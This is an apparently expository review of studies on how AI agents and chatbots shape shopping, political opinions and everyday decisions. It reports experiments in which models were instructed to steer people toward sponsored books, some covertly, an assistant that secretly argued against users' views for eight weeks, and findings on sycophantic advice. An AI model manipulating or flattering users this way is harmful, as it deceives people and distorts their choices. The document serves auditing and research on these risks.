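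Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to Claude or GPT-4.1, but adding that the customer was price-sensitive had a much larger effect. For GPT-4.1, the estimated value of a top-row place fell from about 97% of the price to 7%, and the value of an "Overall Pick" label fell from 64% to 1%. However, the agent also became less willing to pay for quality, and a rating 0.1 stars higher was now worth only about 5% of the price, so a customer who mentions price may save money but get a worse product.

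These figures don't prove that an agent made a mistake, because reasonable customers differ on how much a better rating is worth. Allouah and colleagues also tested choices with one right answer. When one of eight otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it 9.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some agents identified the better offer but rejected it, citing a preference for the "standard" price or a possible display error. This kind of test is a good place to start because differences in taste can't justify a wrong answer.

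### Updates and rewritten listings

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the official version clearly favoured the top one. The most popular product also changed in several categories, including office lamps, although the shop sold the same goods. The official version's preference for the top row then grew between August and September 2025, even though the model's name stayed the same. The numbers for these models are now mainly of historical interest, but the instability matters to anyone who relies on an old audit.

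Sellers can also adapt to the agents. In each category, Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random from those that had made any sales. They showed GPT-4.1 the page and the sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the product's title without inventing features. They repeated the 200 shopping trips with the new title. The products' market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the shopper, 5.6 when GPT-4.1 was and 4.8 when Gemini was.

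The effects varied widely around these averages. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a mouse pad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. The new title had "Large" near the start and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward. Only one seller rewrote a title in each test, so the gains came from rivals who left theirs unchanged. If every seller rewrote their titles, much of the advantage could disappear.

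Whether customers lose may depend on how the website ranks products. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a website and six sellers learned by trial and error what earned them most. The study measured customers' benefit as the quality of what they bought minus its price. When only the sellers learned, this benefit rose by 9.6%, because better sellers had more money to spend on their listings. When only the website learned, it began to favour sellers who paid for a high position, and the benefit fell by 27%. When both learned, the benefit fell by 37.1%.

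The shopping agent here was a formula, so this is an argument about incentives rather than evidence about real agents. The formula was also written so that a rewritten listing works better in a prominent position, which accounts for some of the extra harm when both sides learned. Still, the argument gives auditors a reason to test rewritten listings and paid positions together.

### Putting a price on a seller's claim

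Counting how often an agent picks a product with a certain claim cannot show how strong the claim is once the agent picks it nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoided this limit by raising the price until the claim stopped working. They offered models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price in steps from 0 to 26%. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest rise g at which the model's rate of choosing the product, S(g), falls to one half:

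PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

For example, if the model chose the product 60% of the time at a 12% higher price and 40% of the time at an 18% higher price, the price-equivalent would be about 15%. The researchers ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with six pairs of headphones and six coffee machines. Each product appeared first equally often, both with and without the sentence. The table shows the price-equivalents for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only conventional language model that received every sentence.

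| Sentence added to the description | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Recommended by experts on the product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
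| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | over 26% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as having few left in stock 95% of the time, but a 1.6% price rise cancelled the effect. It chose the headphones described as ones that "9 out of 10 buyers" keep only 72% of the time, but that effect survived a much larger price rise. Comparing only how often each was chosen would therefore give the wrong answer about which description had more influence.

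The last row is the clearest evidence of a fault because both sentences give the same fact. A claim about 100,000 customers, by contrast, may be a good reason to trust a product if it is true. The effect of a recommendation also depended on who was recommending what. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

Other models gave quite different results. The expert recommendation's price-equivalent was 19.8% for GPT-4o but 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Claude also favored the recommended product when prices were equal, but was much less likely to choose it when it cost more. Amazon's Nova Micro bought the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. For a model like that, a large price-equivalent may reflect indifference to price rather than a strong response to the claim. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend always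 testing price alone as well.

Differences in price sensitivity also help explain why the figures in Allouah's shop were so much larger. Its products differed in brand and design, which gave agents more reasons to accept a higher price, whereas Buecheler's products were nearly identical, so price stood out. Sellers can't use either set of figures to work out what a label is worth on a real website, but both are useful for comparing labels under the same conditions.

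Even then, small differences mean little. For the claim about 10,000 customers, the estimates for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to over 26%, and rewording the request to the model moved some results by up to eight points. An auditor also has to check for agents that choose by position alone. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time, so once the order was balanced, it appeared to choose each product 50% of the time, as an indifferent agent would.

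### How an assistant sways a human shopper

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 e-books, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive the one they picked. Those in the chat conditions talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each request, the software found the five closest matches in the catalogue and randomly marked one as sponsored.

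Two of the five conditions, the search page and the neutral chat, only placed sponsored books first. In the other three, the agent tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these gave the agent no further instructions, another showed people a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the third told the agent to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
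|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. Persuasion had a large effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

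Salvi and colleagues sorted the descriptions in the three persuasion conditions by technique. When the models were not told to hide their aim, they used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They also added caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have found little wrong with most of the conversations.

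People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the agent had discouraged them from choosing the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the models decided which techniques to use and may have chosen them to suit each person. Still, it suggests that an auditor can test agents cheaply, without participants, by comparing the length of the descriptions and the number of caveats for sponsored and unsponsored products. In the persuasion condition without labels, the sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer on average.

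The effect could differ in size in ordinary shopping. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed one of the best defences against a biased description. The search page used only the original descriptions, with no persuasive text written for the sponsored books, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation persuades better than ordinary advertising copy.

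### Why labels and warnings did so little

The label and warning reduced the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A simple 95% confidence interval based on the published standard errors runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the data do not rule out a larger benefit. The researchers ran the labelled condition in February 2026, two weeks after the unlabelled one, which also weakens the comparison. But even a fall of 12 points would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the share on the search page.

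Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it with the agent's arguments. Shoppers can learn from a label that someone paid for a book to appear, but not that the agent has played down the other four. The models wrote in much the same way with or without the label, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The researchers first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, and anyone who said no scored zero for detection. The low detection rates may therefore leave out people in the labelled condition who saw the labels but still thought the agent was fair. In the persuasion condition without labels, only 22.3% reported bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the agent had promoted.

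Hiding the persuasion made it weaker as well as harder to notice. The models personalised their praise less and described the other books more fully, and the share choosing sponsored books fell to 40.7%, still well above the 26.8% in the neutral chat. A company worried about complaints might accept the smaller effect because it was less likely to be discovered.

### Were the shoppers harmed?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants in each condition kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. Most people who had kept their book still did. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents had convinced participants, since people who had merely given in to pressure should have been eager to take the money.

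That is good evidence that the sponsored books were not much worse than the alternatives, but it does not show that the shoppers lost nothing. Someone who keeps a book values it at more than $1, but might have valued another book at $5. Most people in every condition took the dollar, so the test is a weak measure of how much they would have liked the books they never chose. Participants also made the first decision while they still believed what the agent had told them. Once they learned the truth, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

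The design also kept the possible harm small. Each sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches to the shopper's request. Real advertisers choose what to promote, and the product with the largest advertising budget could be a loan with high fees, which would cost a shopper much more than a slightly less enjoyable novel.

The agent wronged the shoppers by the standard of fair advice, because it led many of them to books they would not have chosen from neutral descriptions, and few noticed why. It is still unknown how much worse off this left them. A better test would show people neutral descriptions of the sponsored book and its closest rival after they chose, and let them switch for free. For financial products, an auditor could calculate the extra fees directly.

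### What assistant makers do and promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are clearly labeled and appear separately from the answers, and that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats. Only adults on the Free and Go plans, the two cheapest, see ads. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.

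Some of these promises are firmer than others. OpenAI says the independence of its answers "will always remain true", but it presents its ban on advertisements near health, mental health and politics as a rule for the test period, and says it will expand as its safeguards mature.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were available in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers. Google was more cautious in January, showing advertisements in the AI summaries above its search results but not in its Gemini chatbot app (Fortune, 2026).

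OpenAI chooses advertisements to match the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, earlier ones. The system that chooses them is separate from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model reads the chat and suggests possible advertisements, and the software also turns the chat into search queries. Advertisers cannot see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts led to their advertisements, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. This protects users' privacy, but advertisers' reports will not help an outsider work out why someone saw a particular advertisement. Researchers have begun to study the question from the user's side, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*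 (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements.

If the system works as OpenAI describes, it is much closer to the bookshop's neutral chat than to its persuasive one, so the 61.2% figure should not be applied to it. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September that the company was also testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that these chats are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The closest condition in the bookshop is persuasion with labels, where most people chose a sponsored book. The comparison is uncertain because someone who has deliberately clicked on an advertisement may be more sceptical, or may already want to buy.

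OpenAI also says its measures of user trust have remained strong. This is weak evidence that advertising has not changed the answers, because people in the bookshop rarely noticed when an agent was steering them. A more direct test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often it recommends that company's products. Rivals that do not advertise would serve as the control group, since a model update could change the recommendations for all companies.

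## Measuring influence on political opinions

In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues could count the sponsored books people chose. Researchers can't directly observe a change in political opinion, so they have to ask people what they think before and after they talk to a chatbot.

### How the experiment works

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as "The government should raise the minimum wage", from 0 to 100. Some then discuss it with a chatbot, while a randomly chosen control group discusses something unrelated or has no conversation. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

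Effect = (average final rating after the conversation) − (average final rating in the control group)

Suppose opponents of a higher minimum wage start with an average rating of 30. Those who talk to a chatbot that argues for the increase finish at 42, while the control group finishes at 33. The chatbot's effect is the 12-point rise in its group minus the 3-point rise in the control group, or 9 points. Control groups can drift like this because some people give an unusually low rating the first time and a more typical one the second time. If a chatbot argues against each person's first answer, this drift looks exactly like persuasion. A follow-up survey some weeks later shows how much of the effect remains.

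The chatbot's instructions determine what the experiment can show. If researchers tell it to persuade, they learn what a campaign, a government or the chatbot's own maker could achieve with it, but not whether its ordinary answers are politically slanted. An auditor has to test persuasiveness and slant separately, because a model with no slant can be very persuasive when told to be, and a slanted one may barely affect anyone.

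### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of chatbots told to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about political issues. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and the table shows how many points each change to the chatbot added.

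| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, models with downloadable weights | +2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.43 |
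| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | +2.94 |

Model size mattered less than post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the difference between them was larger than the 3.19-point gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing. They attribute this difference to post-training, which is likely, although OpenAI does not publish enough detail to confirm it.

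The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Because a small public model can be made this persuasive, a developer's safeguards on its largest models give limited protection.

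Personalisation had a smaller effect than many people fear, with no method adding more than one point. The researchers gave models the user's initial opinion and reasons and, in some conditions, details such as age, gender and party.

Of the eight persuasion strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested, supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. However, the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about these conversations may account for part of the added persuasion.

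### More claims, less accuracy

The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehoods do not necessarily persuade better. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, suspects that a model pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

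Combining the most effective methods produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. A company that trains a model only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of misinformation without intending to.

Some of the effect lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

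### Elections in three countries

In a December 2025 Nature paper, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Participants in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in an upcoming national election. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the participant's views.

About two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points.

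The American effect may have been smaller because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump. About a third of the US effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost.

People can come to like a candidate more without voting for them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that, according to Rand, about one American in 25 changed their voting intention. These accounts could both be true, but neither shows whether or how anyone voted on election day.

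Facts mattered here too, since the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from an earlier election is risky, because the voters and the questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tests chatbots and advertisements together. In two experiments, seven models argued with participants about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The total sample was 19,145 people.

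On immigration, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and a chatbot raised it by 20.3 points. These numbers look larger than Hackenburg's partly because they count people who became supporters, whereas Hackenburg's measure average movement along a scale. The minimum-wage advertisement failed to play, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

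The immigration result is good evidence that a chat persuades more than an advertisement once someone is taking part. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and got several replies, so some of its advantage may come from holding people's attention longer. A campaign would also have to consider how many voters would agree to a chat, since an advertisement reaches people who never asked for it.

The second experiment tested newer models against each participant's own view. After subtracting changes in the control group, the share of participants who changed position was 18.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. Claude models ranked first and Grok last in both experiments. Developers have since replaced all seven models.

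Chen and colleagues also gave half of the chatbots Hackenburg's instruction to use facts and evidence, which did not make them more persuasive overall. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helped Claude and Grok, but those gains were small compared with their margins of error. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most persuasive prompt for one model will be the most persuasive for another.

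### From paid conversations to ordinary use

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money, and those in Lin's study also knew that it would try to persuade them. Outside these studies, voters can ignore a political chatbot, and most never start a conversation with one. However, Hackenburg's participants continued for seven turns on average, although they could have stopped after two without losing any pay.

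*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test of the objection. The researchers built an assistant with web search and voice input, and 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

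| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (not significant) | 21 points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, mainly because the assistant had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions.

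The researchers also estimated the effect on people whom the message reached. Being in the covert group raised the share of users who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through those messages, the effect on the people who received one because of it is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is probably a weak argument. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

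The tenfold difference is somewhat misleading because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while covert messages could be weeks old by the final survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, 60% of an effect remained after three weeks, and Hackenburg's effects fell to about 40% of their original size in a month. At those rates, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to between 0.14 and 0.22, or two to three times the covert effect on people who received a message. This rough calculation suggests that the covert messages were more effective than the tenfold difference implies. They were also rare, however, and that remains the biggest obstacle for anyone trying to influence users this way.

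Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. This suspicion may make the assistant less persuasive, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) finds that people are harder to persuade when they believe a model is biased.

The experiment may still understate the danger, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and covered only one issue, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. But the researchers also chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which may have made the effect larger.

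### Elections in real conversations

Usage data also suggest that chatbots have few opportunities to influence political opinions. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. This is compatible with Van Green's finding that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information, because a survey counts someone as a user even if they ask about the election in only one of 200 conversations.

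Voters who do ask chatbots may get bad information even if nobody is trying to persuade them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates before the midterms. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. Neither report shows how many votes these answers changed.

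Velez's result applies to a company that quietly steers its own assistant. An outside group can send messages or flood social media without waiting for users to raise a subject. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had begun testing whether its models could plan and run such influence campaigns on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

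### Slant in ordinary answers

Developers measure political slant by examining a model's answers, which is cheaper than recruiting people but does not show whether the answers influence users. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic aims for a model to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test sends the model matching requests from each side. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens it. A model then grades whether the two answers are equally helpful.

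Fortune (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The small gaps at the top are weak evidence of real differences, because Anthropic used its own model as the main grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the company also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

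OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and tests for bias with 500 prompts on 100 topics. *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5* (2025) gives the main results: GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of bias. Bias appeared most often when a prompt was emotionally charged. The 0.01% figure depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias, and at that rate up to 100,000 of every billion answers would show signs of it.

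Two answers can be equally long and confident in these tests even if one contains more errors. In Lin's study, the arguments for right-leaning candidates contained more errors than those for left-leaning candidates. An auditor should therefore check the facts in both answers as well as their tone.

A model might also argue more effectively for one side. In Chen's second experiment, every model moved people further when it argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 26.2% of those who opposed the liberal position and 11.8% of those who supported it. In Velez's open conversation, by contrast, supporters of basic income moved more than opponents. People on the two sides differ in how easily they change their minds, so neither result shows that a model has a political preference.

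### Which changes of opinion are acceptable?

An assistant that never changed anyone's opinion would be a poor source of information. For example, someone who learns what a tax proposal would cost may have a good reason to stop supporting it. An auditor therefore needs a standard that distinguishes this kind of influence from manipulation without judging which policies are right.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard for influence on political opinions from deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their views again. The argument for using the change in their views as a benchmark is that people with opposing politics might accept the process as fair even if they dislike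 the outcome.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, either about a group of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

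The two moved in the same direction more often than chance would explain. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issues mattered, not just using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some much more than others.

In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

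The biggest weakness of the standard is that people value deliberative polls for their process, but the benchmark compares only the results. If deliberation made people more favourable to wind power, a chatbot could score well by inventing facts that moved them the same way. The researchers acknowledge that similar changes in opinion may have quite different causes, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

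A low score can also mislead, because a chatbot that gave users better information than the poll's briefing material did might rightly move them in the opposite direction. Someone also has to choose that material and the experts, and no choice is completely neutral. Old polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. The method has so far been tried only on Americans. More than half of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots themselves, so there is less evidence on ordinary politics than the total suggests.

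DeliberationBench is most useful as a warning system. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from a recent poll, an auditor should read the conversations to find out why, especially if the change would benefit the model's maker. The auditor should also check whether the model's claims were true, whether it left out important opposing arguments, and whether users knew it was trying to persuade them. Velez's covert assistant would fail the last check even though it changed few minds. A chatbot that openly argued for a policy with accurate facts could pass even if its effect were much larger.

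## Measuring the effect of everyday advice on choices

Studies of political persuasion mostly record opinions. Advice about money, work or relationships also leads to decisions, some of which researchers can observe directly. Often they instead ask people what they think or intend to do, and these answers don't always match what people choose when something is at stake. The main worry about everyday advice is that a sycophantic chatbot, which supports whatever a user is already inclined to do, could push people toward more extreme versions of their plans.

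### How slanted advice can make choices less extreme

Suppose two people each have $100 to invest. One is leaning toward investing $70 and the other $30, but the best amount for both is $50. A sycophantic chatbot shifts its advice by $10 toward each person's leaning, so it recommends $60 to the first and $40 to the second. Each person then invests halfway between their own figure and the one they think the chatbot really supports.

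If both take the advice at face value, they invest $65 and $35. The gap between them shrinks from $40 to $30 because the advice, though slanted toward each person's view, is still less extreme than their own plans. If they know about the $10 slant and allow for it, they invest $60 and $40, and the gap shrinks to $20. The table also includes a chatbot with a larger slant.

| Slant | Recommended amounts | Final gap, advice taken at face value | Final gap, users allow for a $10 slant |
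|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $60 and $40 | $30 | $20 |
| $30 | $80 and $20 | $50 | $40 |

The more slanted chatbot leaves users $20 further apart than the less slanted one, whichever way they read the advice. A researcher who compared only the two chatbots would see that difference but could not tell whether either had made people more extreme than they would have been alone. The experiment needs a control group that decides without a chat to measure that.

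### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group in their experiment with 1,500 people and thirty decisions. Most of the decisions involved real money. In one, participants divided $3 with a stranger, and in another they put money into a real fund and received its value a year later. Participants in the two chat conditions talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. They usually started by sending a ready-made message about which way they were leaning.

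The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument suited the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet people who leaned toward a higher number chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people in the control group, and people who leaned toward a lower number chose 0.103 higher. The change in the gap between them was therefore

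−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations

Without a chat, the two sides were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of that gap. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, in which people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

The researchers told a second version of the chatbot to help people feel confident about their leaning. It was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that suited the user. People who talked to it ended up about as far apart as those who had no chat, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the narrowing seen with the first chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, they would have found a gap 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic one, which could easily be mistaken for proof that flattery makes people more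 extreme.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10.0% predicted a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. The survey explained sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have led more of them to predict a widening, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since two people may have good reasons to give different amounts to a stranger. Better evidence of benefit comes from tasks with a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, where the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. On tasks without a correct answer, people felt more confident that they had chosen well, but there is no way to check whether they had.

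### Do users discount flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from a chatbot's arguments and allow for its usual slant, so they are misled only when it is more sycophantic than they expect. In the invented example, people who allow for a $10 slant move closer together when the slant is $10, but stay where they were when it is $30. The experiment showed the same pattern.

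Some of the data fit this account. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and among people who used AI at least weekly, who should know best what to expect. Chat length made no clear difference, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

But the example also shows that people's choices can move closer together when they take slanted advice at face value, so the main result does not prove that users discount the advice. Frequent users also found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may simply have given the advice more weight. These analyses were exploratory. Researchers could test for discounting directly by telling some users how slanted the chatbot is and checking whether their choices change.

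Products could still become sycophantic enough to cause harm, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise in sycophancy after 2024. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none matched the more sycophantic version. The test covered only the first reply, and a model might become more sycophantic over a long conversation.

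### Willingness to repair a conflict

The best-known evidence of harm concerns personal disputes, where people may be more attached to their own side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

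The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read one reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a 1-to-7 scale, after the sycophantic version.

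| | Imagined dispute, experiment 1 | Imagined dispute, experiment 2 | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

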